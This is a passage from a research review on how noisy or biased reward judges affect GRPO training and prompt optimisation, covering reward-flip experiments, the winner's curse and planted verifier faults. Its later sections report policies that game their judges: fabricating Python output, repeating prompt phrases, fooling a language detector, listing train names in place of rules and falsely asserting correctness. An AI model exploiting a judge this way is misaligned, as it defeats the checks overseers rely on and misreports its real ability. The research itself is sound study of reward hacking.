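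What happens in the long run depends on the sign of *J*, according to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They treat each question as a contest between good and bad solutions and derive an equation for *p*, the share of bad ones, under GRPO:

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. If *J* is above zero, *p* shrinks towards zero, however noisy the judge is. If *J* is zero, *p* changes only by chance. If *J* is below zero, the bad solutions take over. As long as *J* is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, which the paper sums up as "rate, not fate". When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy on held-out tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

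However, the same equation predicts slower learning late in training if the judge rejects some good outputs. With a perfect judge, the share of bad solutions eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so ten times as many steps cut it to a hundredth. With false negatives, it falls in inverse proportion to time, so ten times as many steps cut it only to a tenth. Real runs stop long before this limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares the end points of Rad and colleagues' runs at a *J* of 0.3. Accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards. The gap between 16.0% and 14.6% is small, but the theory can't explain it if only *J* matters.

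A KL penalty can also turn a difference in speed into a difference in outcome. Noise weakens the reward's pull on the policy but not the penalty's pull back towards the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training under a fixed penalty then settles at a strictly lower accuracy, though still above the reference model's. In their model of GRPO, the policy settles where

log-odds of a correct output = log-odds under the reference model + *J* ÷ (β × σ)

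with β as the strength of the penalty. Take a question that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, and set β to 1. Clean training settles at about 68%, and training with the *J* = 0.7 judge at about 50%. With β at 0.1, however, both end above 99.9%. So the penalty explains a large loss only if it is strong.

### What happened when researchers flipped rewards

Noise seemed to do surprisingly little harm in the best-known experiment. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems scored by a program. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four outputs, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where *J*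 is zero, training collapsed, as the theory predicts.

The result at 40% is better than the theory predicts. *J* is only 0.2 there, which should make learning about five times slower, yet accuracy had levelled off within the first 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suspected that many outputs with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit. Apparently the model could already solve most of these problems and only needed encouragement to write out its reasoning. This makes the experiment a lenient test of how much noise a policy can tolerate when learning something new. Researchers also disagree about whether Qwen models had already seen MATH-500 problems. If they had, the test would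 be even more lenient.

Other models did worse. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same set-up when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. At that noise level *J* is 0.4, which should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues blame the model's weak reasoning and note that it also underperformed without noise. Instability may be part of the explanation, since a model that loses ground even with accurate rewards has little margin for noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes a separate coding experiment with clean rewards in which Llama-3.1-8B's score reached 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

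Plesner and colleagues' main experiments tested whether it matters which errors occur together. Their policies wrote short Python programs, and the reward was the share of three tests that each program passed. The researchers corrupted the test results in four ways, always with a probability of 10%, and then evaluated the trained models with the correct tests.

| Rewards during training | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
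|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results reversed for a whole group of outputs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results reversed for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results reversed for single outputs | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results reversed | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered performance by about a point or less, while errors that affected outputs separately lowered it by three to five points. Most of the corrupted settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but in both models each kind of whole-group error did less harm than either kind of separate error. With whole-group reversals, the Qwen model stayed within one point of the clean result up to a noise rate of 20% and lost about two points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of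 1.8.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so with a reversal probability *q* the average advantage is (1 − 2*q*) times the clean one. The ranking within a group is either entirely right or entirely reversed, and it is usually right. If every output in a group fails, reversal does no harm, because the rewards are still tied. Independent errors can break such ties. In a group of eight failed outputs, independent reversals at 10% produce at least one false success 57% of the time. If there is exactly one, its advantage is about 2.6, and the policy moves strongly towards a bad output. These moves cancel out only over many groups.

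Lv and colleagues reversed rewards by question because they expected separate errors to do little more than slow convergence. This expectation doesn't necessarily conflict with Plesner and colleagues' numbers, since slower learning lowers the final score when training stops at a preset point.

This kind of schedule also helps explain the heaviest losses. El Mansouri and colleagues reversed rewards independently for each output, trained for a fixed number of passes over the data and kept a KL penalty. They mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, so the signal shrinks to exactly *J* times its original size.

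| Policy and benchmark | Clean accuracy | With *J* = 0.7 | With *J* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Across all the noise levels tested, losses ranged from 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B at a *J* of 0.3) to 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B at a *J* of 0.1). Losses varied almost as widely between models at a single *J*, from 0.2 to 27.4 points in the last column. At that *J*, a Llama model lost least and a Qwen model lost most, which doesn't fit the idea that Qwen models tolerate noise and Llama models don't. Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise, which suggests that chance differences between runs amount to a point or two.

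Part of the damage may come from the set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues' main runs omitted ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues also propose estimating FP and FN on a sample with known answers and correcting the rewards accordingly. In Dr. GRPO, this amounts to dividing every advantage by *J*, which restores the signal's strength relative to the KL penalty but removes none of the noise. At a *J* of 0.3, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3%, about halfway back to the clean result, so at least that part of the loss looks like slower learning.

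### Which of these experiments resembles a real judge?

An LLM judge at a temperature above zero draws new noise for each output it scores, so its errors resemble the separate errors that did more harm in Plesner and colleagues' comparison. But their experiments are too harsh a test, because they reversed the rewards of plainly correct and plainly wrong outputs as often as those of doubtful ones. A judge probably changes its verdict mostly on doubtful ones, which would fit the concentration of flips in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, and confusing two outputs of nearly equal quality does little harm to the policy.

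The errors of rule-based judges can cluster by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model answer about 25,000 maths questions eight times each and checked where the judge's errors fell. Errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight outputs give about as much information about the error rate as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent outputs. Clustering was strong for fractions, square roots and intervals, presumably because a program that can't read a fraction rejects it in all eight outputs. Xin points out that some of the correlation may come from hard questions. Either way, the judge is deterministic, and its errors recur whenever the same form of answer does. Averaging over more outputs to the same question does little to reduce their effect, and the results for random flips may not apply.

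### Why the best of several scores is too high

In training, each update is a weighted sum of scores, so positive and negative errors offset each other. They don't when the optimiser simply picks the highest score. If four prompts are equally good and their scores are unbiased but noisy, the prompt with the most favourable error wins, and its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

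Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large it should be in prompt search. In the loops they study, a model proposes *K* rewrites of the current prompt, scores them on a selection set of *n* items and adopts the best one if it beats the current prompt. For the best-scoring rewrite, the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average by

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × √(*s*² + *e*²) × κ + *c*

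where

- *s* is the standard deviation of true quality among the rewrites;
- *e* is the standard deviation of the error that belongs to each rewrite alone, so that *e*² is a variance per item divided by *n*;
- *h*² = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²) is the share of the differences between scores that reflects real quality;
- κ is the expected maximum of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen;
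- *c* is the average error that all rewrites share because they face the same current prompt and the same items. It is zero on a fresh selection set.

Suppose four rewrites are equally good, so that *s* and *h*² are zero, and the error variance is 0.05 per item, the middle of the range that Hu and Tang observed. With 16 items, *e* is √(0.05 ÷ 16), or 5.6 percentage points, and the winner's measured gain is 5.8 points too high on average. With 256 items, both *e* and the average overstatement are 1.4 points. Reducing the overstatement to a quarter takes sixteen times as many items because *e* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

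The problem is smaller, but still present, when the rewrites really differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points and the selection set has 16 items, the winner scores about 7.7 points above the average rewrite. Less than half of that gain, 3.4 points, is real and the other 4.3 points are luck, but selection is still worth doing in this case.

The formula covers the best rewrite before the loop decides whether to adopt it. If most rewrites are harmful, that decision makes matters worse, because they pass only when the error favours them. A single rewrite that is 5.6 points worse than the current prompt, scored with an error of the same size, has a 16% chance of appearing better. When it does, its apparent gain averages about 2.9 points, and the loop records a 5.6-point loss as progress. Harmful rewrites are common. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the first rewrite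 of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace.

### How far prompt searches overstate their progress

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study, in which Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), sorting banking queries (Banking77) or solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop used the same selection set throughout, and Hu and Tang measured accuracy separately on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 selection items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

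An inflated reported score does not always mean a poor choice of prompt, but on TREC it did. When the selection set had 256 items instead of 16, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, a larger selection set brought no clear benefit, perhaps because there was little improvement to find, as no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

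Published optimisers show the same inflation. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, described earlier, with a current 4-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the tasks and a larger one proposing the prompts. The results below are for 16 selection items and 1,000 scored outputs.

| Task | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
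| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 items, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. Yet GEPA's held-out gains did not grow with the size of the selection set, even in longer runs on TREC and Banking77. A smaller set needs fewer scored outputs per candidate, so the optimiser could try more candidates. After 2,250 scored outputs, it had collected 91 candidate prompts with 16 items and only 9 with 256. The extra candidates roughly made up for the noisier choices between them. When GEPA started from an already strong prompt, there was much less room for improvement. With 16 items, it then reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

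MIPROv2 searches within a fixed pool of proposed prompts, so it can't make up for noise by proposing more prompts. On TREC, its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, it returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although their selection scores implied a 5-point gain.

### A perfectly repeatable judge has the same problem

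The judge in all these experiments was a program that compared each answer with a known label, so its scoring had no random noise. Nearly all the error came from the choice of questions. A prompt that happens to suit the 16 questions in the selection set scores better than it should, and scoring the same answers again gives the same result.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate these two sources in their notation. A prompt's score on an item depends on the item and on a separate variable for the randomness of execution. Deterministic evaluation is the special case without that variable. The winner's curse remains in this case because the search still scored prompts on only a sample of the items they will be used on.

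Even a few thousand items are not always enough. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with a starting prompt, on 3,584 comments with human labels. They ran the model at temperature 0 and measured each prompt's accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments it handled worst. The best of the 36 prompts gained 1.9 percentage points. If none of them had been better than the starting prompt, the best one would still have gained an average of 2.7 points by chance. Worst-group accuracy is especially noisy because each group contains only some of the comments.

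How much a judge's own noise adds to the overstatement depends on the kind of score. Each candidate's error variance is the sum of the item variance and the judge's noise variance, divided by the number of items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which becomes a variance of 0.0044 when the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding this to an item variance of 0.05 raises the overstatement in the example with four prompts and 16 items from 5.8 to 6.0 points. Graded scores may vary less between items than pass/fail results do, which would make the judge's share larger. A pass/fail judge that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would raise the overstatement to about 9 points.

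With a graded judge like this one, it is therefore better to use calls to score more items than to score the same items repeatedly. Scoring 16 items four times each leaves the overstatement at about 5.8 points, while scoring 64 items once each reduces it to 3.0.

More comparisons don't always make up for a poor judge. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to compare the outputs of two prompts at a time, concentrating on pairs whose order was still uncertain. With 20 prompts and a judge that always favoured the more accurate one, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, it reached second place on an object-tracking task but stayed between sixth and eighth on a geometry task, where the judge picked the correct answer only slightly more often than chance. If the judge's errors were random, they would eventually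 cancel, though slowly. The lack of visible progress fits at least as well with errors that consistently favoured the wrong prompts, which more comparisons would not cancel. A stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, led to better prompts.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If some prompts are adopted because of lucky scores, it seems sensible to make the adoption rule stricter. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules. One used a conventional significance test and adopted a rewrite only if its advantage was unlikely to be due to chance. Another discounted each measured gain according to how often rewrites had really helped in a pilot study. A third chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half.

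None of these rules beat the simple rule of adopting whatever scored higher. With 16 items, the discounting rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, and neither difference was statistically clear. The significance test lowered the TREC score by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger, because it rejected real improvements along with those due to chance.

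Reusing the selection set may explain why the simple rule holds up so well. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 80% on the selection set because it happens to suit those items. A rewrite that has a true accuracy of 75% and also scores 75% will be rejected. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The current prompt's inflated score makes it harder to replace, which keeps out harmful rewrites and some good ones. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When a rewrite replaced a prompt that had won an earlier selection on the same 16 items, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, while the formula for a fresh set predicted 9.7. In one small trial, they drew a new selection set in every round, which removes the current prompt's advantage, and the final prompts were no better.

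With a deterministic judge, lock-in can last indefinitely, because scoring the current prompt again gives the same 80% every time, as long as the model's answers don't change. A noisy judge would sometimes give it a lower score, allowing a rival prompt to replace it.

### What repeatability is good for

The most obvious benefit of deterministic scoring is that it removes run-to-run noise, which makes each training update more precise. This helps most when the outputs in a group are close in quality. It also stops GRPO from assigning full-sized advantages to groups whose scores differ only because of noise.

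Comparisons between two versions of a prompt benefit even more. When both versions answer the same questions, as in Marchenko and Somov's tests, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out of the difference, but the judge's noise doesn't, because it is independent for each score. Suppose an edit improves 10 of 200 outputs by one point on a ten-point scale and leaves the other 190 unchanged, so the average rises by 0.05 points. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points per score, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.06, most of it from the unchanged outputs. It would take more than 1,000 questions for the improvement to reach two standard errors. A deterministic judge would show a rise of exactly 0.05, because it gives identical outputs identical scores.

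A deterministic judge also makes caching safe. A developer can store each output's score and look it up instead of paying for another call, because the judge would return the same number. With a noisy judge, the stored score is one random draw. If that draw was too high, the output keeps the inflated score for as long as the cache lasts, whereas repeated scoring would have averaged out the error.

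Stored scores also let researchers replay a search exactly. GEPA scores a candidate on the selection set once and keeps the result, so Hu and Tang could work out from the logs which prompt it would have returned after any smaller number of scored outputs, without rerunning the search. Xin used stored outputs to replay GRPO's advantages under four versions of a rule-based judge. Switching from one version to another reversed the sign of an output's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. With a noisy judge, some of those reversals would have happened by chance, and Xin would have had to score every output several times to identify them.

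## What happens when a judge makes the same mistake every time?

A recurring mistake does the most damage when it overrates a kind of output that the policy can learn to produce more often. Training may then stall at a mediocre level or destroy abilities the model had at the start. Many recurring mistakes do much less harm, because the policy learns to avoid them or rarely triggers them.

### Faults planted in a perfect judge

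In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared different mistakes under the same conditions by starting with a judge that is always right and adding one fault at a time. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answer, so they could track true accuracy throughout training alongside the faulty judge's proxy score. They trained two base models (without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and groups of four outputs.

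Some faults were random, with the judge accepting 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejecting 20% or 50% of correct ones, regardless of what the output contained. The others were systematic and occurred whenever the output met a certain condition. One version of the judge accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, and another accepted any output containing a certain keyword. Others rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker or were in English.

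Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- Ideal: the judge makes practically no errors, and true accuracy rises as it should.
- Delay: true accuracy rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: true accuracy rises, then levels off well below the ideal result.
- Collapse: true accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

After training, they tested each model on 500 new problems. The table gives pass@1, the chance that a single output is correct. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

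| Fault in the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
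| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's performance by at most about three points, consistent with the experiments on random flips in the previous section, but they lowered OLMo's by more. Systematic false positives hurt both models far more than random errors did. The same pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

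Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the judge rejected every correct answer in English, almost no output earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that misled the language detector. After that, both models could learn arithmetic from the judge's scores. If the judge rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy can't avoid the errors this way and learns nothing about those questions.

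### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of their outputs and then solved the problem as before, mostly correctly. But once nearly every output contains the word, nearly every output scores 1, so most groups are tied and the model stops improving. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen still solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect judge.

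Rewarding "python" taught the models to write a piece of Python code followed by made-up output, as if the code had run. For the example above, one model gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. The judge rewarded this habit every time, and the models lost the ability to work the problem out. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the problems.

So the outcome depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

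conditional advantage of a trigger = average true advantage of the outputs that contain it

An output's true advantage is the GRPO advantage it would get from a perfect judge. Suppose one output in a group of four is correct. Its true advantage is 1.73, and each wrong output's is −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct output and one wrong one, the trigger's conditional advantage in this group is the average of their true advantages, 0.58. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than other outputs for the same question.

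The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. They took the phrases from the model's own outputs and measured how often each occurred before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that the judge always accepts | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
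| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, so the judge began with similar error rates. Rewarding "to the result" led to a plateau, because the phrase is part of normal working ("add 776.7711 to the result"). Rewarding "reason step by" led to collapse, because the phrase comes from the prompt and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

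"Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was half as common and did almost no damage. This may be because a rarer phrase appears in fewer groups. If outputs are independent, a phrase that occurs in 12.8% of them appears in about 42% of groups of four, while one that occurs in 5.9% appears in about 22%. In groups without the harmful phrase, the judge's scores are accurate and reinforce correct outputs. Correct outputs seldom contain that phrase, so if it is rare, it can die out before it spreads. A rare but helpful phrase like "add the first" spreads along with the correct outputs.

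The judge's initial error rate would not have predicted this. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the judge at first accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers, which gives a *J* (one minus both error rates) of at least 0.85. If the errors were random, that would slow learning slightly. But the theory of random errors assumes a fixed error rate, and here the rate rises as the policy learns to write the trigger.

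Egashira and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the judge that accepts answers close to the truth. They halved its tolerance, so that it accepted only errors above the true value, or only errors below it. This judge accepts fewer wrong answers than the original, yet true accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. One-sided tolerance probably pulls the policy away from the truth. If the right answer is 100 and the judge accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest number to aim for is 100, but if it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest number is 105.

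Conditional advantage and initial frequency predict the outcome only roughly. Each phrase had only one run, and all the phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of outputs at the start. The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model collapsed at tolerances that had produced plateaus in the base models. It never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive fault in the main experiment had no effect on it.

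### A fault that fires only some of the time

These faults occurred every time their conditions held. Egashira and colleagues also tested less repeatable versions, in which each fault had an 80% or 50% chance of occurring when its condition held.

When the "python" fault fired 100% of the time, training collapsed. At 80%, learning was much slower, but the models did not fully collapse. Qwen's true accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps and reached a middling level by the end. At 50%, neither model exploited the fault, and training was close to normal. The faults that had caused plateaus also did less harm when they fired less often.

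The experiment varied the judge's randomness and the size of its bias together, so it can't show which of them turned a harmless fault into a disastrous one. A fault that occurs on half of the runs adds half as much reward on average as one that occurs every time. As the previous section showed, the expected update depends only on a judge's long-run average score for each output, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A deterministic judge that always gave a wrong "python" output half a point would produce the same expected update as a judge that gives it a full point on half of its runs.

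How often the judge accepts wrong outputs containing "python" could be enough to explain the results. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with LLM judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they point out that a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other outputs in its group. If the judge accepts wrong outputs containing "python" half the time, they would do better than average at the start, when about 20% of Qwen's outputs are correct. Once more than half of the outputs are correct, they would do worse than average and become rarer. If the judge accepts them 80% of the time, their advantage lasts longer, but correct outputs still score higher, so the policy can recover. If the judge always accepts them, they score as well as correct outputs, and the reward no longer pushes the policy to recover. The same reasoning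 applies to a deterministic judge that gives partial credit.

Gupta and Joshi give another reason in their survey, which is that a fault that fires half the time has too low a conditional advantage. This doesn't fit the definition, because conditional advantage depends on how good the outputs with the trigger really are, not on how often the faulty judge rewards them.

Randomness may still matter once GRPO normalises the scores. Suppose a group has four wrong outputs, one of which contains "python". If the judge always gives that output half a point, its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had earned a full point, because GRPO rescales the difference. If the judge instead gives it a full point half the time, its advantage is 1.73 on those runs and 0 on the others, when all four scores are tied, for an average of 0.87. In such groups, a small constant bias pushes the policy twice as hard,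 on average, as a random bias of the same average size. If one of the other three outputs is correct, the gap is smaller, with an average advantage of 0.30 under the constant bias and 0.21 under the random one. A direct test would train one policy with constant partial credit and another with random full credit.

A policy can also exploit a pattern that the judge accepts only some of the time. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy adopted a claim that "the answer is correct" from an "advanced algorithm", which the judge accepted on 61% of test problems. This rate was high enough because the policy started with problems that it rarely solved. However, the 61% mostly reflects differences between problems, so these runs don't isolate the effect of randomness either.

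### How greedy decoding can amplify a bias

An LLM judge usually accepts a bad output with some probability, and the decoding method determines how that probability affects the policy's reward. In a hypothetical example, suppose a pass/fail judge has a 60% chance of accepting one kind of bad output. If the judge samples its verdicts, that output gets an average reward of 0.6, whereas with greedy decoding it gets 1 every time. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, the average reward is 0.4 with sampling and 0 with greedy decoding.

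Greedy decoding removes a judge's weak biases and turns stronger ones into full rewards, which can make the judge look safer than it is. Suppose 5% of bad outputs contain a certain phrase, and the judge accepts these 60% of the time but other bad outputs only 10% of the time.

| Share of bad outputs that the judge accepts | Sampled verdicts | Greedy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, when 5% contain the phrase | 12.5% | 5% |
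| If every bad output contains the phrase | 60% | 100% |

A test before training would favour greedy decoding, since it cuts the error rate by more than half. But greedy decoding also gives a bad output that contains the phrase the same score as a good one. With sampled verdicts, a good output that the judge accepts 95% of the time still scores clearly higher on average than a bad one that it accepts 60% of the time.

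The probability of acceptance, 0.6, could serve as a repeatable score, like the mean scores described earlier, and it would preserve the good output's lead. The example is simplest for a judge that gives its verdict immediately. If the judge reasons first, greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may end in the less probable verdict.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this in training. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests using the probability that the response is harmless as the reward. For another version, the reward was 1 if the probability of harm was below 50%, and 0 otherwise. They then used a separate model, Qwen3Guard, to look for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed as safe.

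With the thresholded reward, the share of such responses rose by a statistically significant amount in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. With the probability as the reward, the share fell in all 11 runs, which also covered a second policy and a newer version of Jev. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts.

The direction of the effect fits the calculation above, but the mechanism can't be quite the same. Lee and colleagues counted only responses that Jev gave at least a 93% probability of being harmless, and these get almost the same reward with or without the threshold. Tied scores may be part of the explanation. With the threshold, every response got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% without it, and the remaining groups had much larger score differences. The size of the effect is also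 uncertain. When two people checked a sample of responses from the probability runs, they labelled as harmful only 13.3% of those that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed. The thresholded judge still made the policy safer overall, as the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

### Two equally repeatable programs

Comparing two deterministic judges is a cleaner way to separate repeatability from validity. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, some heading east and others west, and the model must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

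One program checked only whether the model's answer gave every train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the trains that go east, without finding any rule. The other program renamed the trains and cars before checking, which makes a list of the old names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model once with each program, for about 500 steps. They scored the answers from both runs with both programs, out of 10. In the run that used the simpler program, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The simpler program's score then kept climbing while the stricter program's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run that used the stricter program, the two scores stayed together throughout. There was only one run of each kind, but the gap was large and lasted for half of the training.

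Some released models also write such lists. In 1,000 of these puzzles, Helff and colleagues found no such lists from Olmo 3 32B and 13 from Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 nano listed trains in 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, but the cause is less certain there because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained that model. Some lists were harder to spot because they were written as a rule, with a long series of "or" clauses naming one car after another.

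Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse mathematically why a fixed judge can have this effect. A pass/fail judge rewards correct outputs and accepted errors equally, so training raises their combined probability without regard to the balance between them. In their model, the share of errors among accepted outputs grows whenever

leakage + *q* × *d*² > 0

Here *q* is the current share of errors among accepted outputs, and *d* measures the difference between the weight changes that favour accepted errors and those that favour correct outputs. Leakage is positive if making correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely than correct outputs. When leakage is negative, it holds accepted errors back. The other term is never negative and grows with *q*, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

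The starting share therefore matters, as it did with the three-word phrases. In a simulation where 10% of accepted outputs were errors at the start, both the proxy score and true accuracy improved. At 30%, true accuracy rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a judge that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They had made the judge's error easy for the model to find by including a wrong answer with the right last two digits in each prompt, and by fine-tuning the model earlier on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

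### Why some faults go unexploited

A policy can exploit a fault only if it sometimes triggers it by chance. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a prediction that a developer can make before training:

exposure = outputs per training step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

One study examined 14 patterns of worthless answer that LLM judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first fine-tuned a policy to produce each pattern at a controlled rate, then trained it against seven judges in 36 runs. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. So the flaw a policy finds first is often not the judge's most serious one.

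Without that fine-tuning, the policy almost never found these patterns. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model, and three training runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and so receive a large advantage.

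A policy finds a judge's bias more easily when the favoured feature tends to appear in good outputs. Wang and colleagues tested eight combinations of a bias and a task. In each, the judge added half a point for a feature such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. The policy began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. On an instruction-following task, outputs with the favoured words were about as likely to be good as other outputs, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in poor outputs, and exploitation of it began at step 478. Six cases are few, but the trend agrees with the experiments on three-word phrases, where rare triggers spread only if they accompanied correct answers.

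Other faults are hard to trigger on purpose. Egashira and colleagues tried a judge that accepted any output within a certain length range. In most of these runs, the judge never accepted more than 30% of wrong answers, and the fault only delayed learning. Wider ranges were easier to hit and caused something closer to a plateau.

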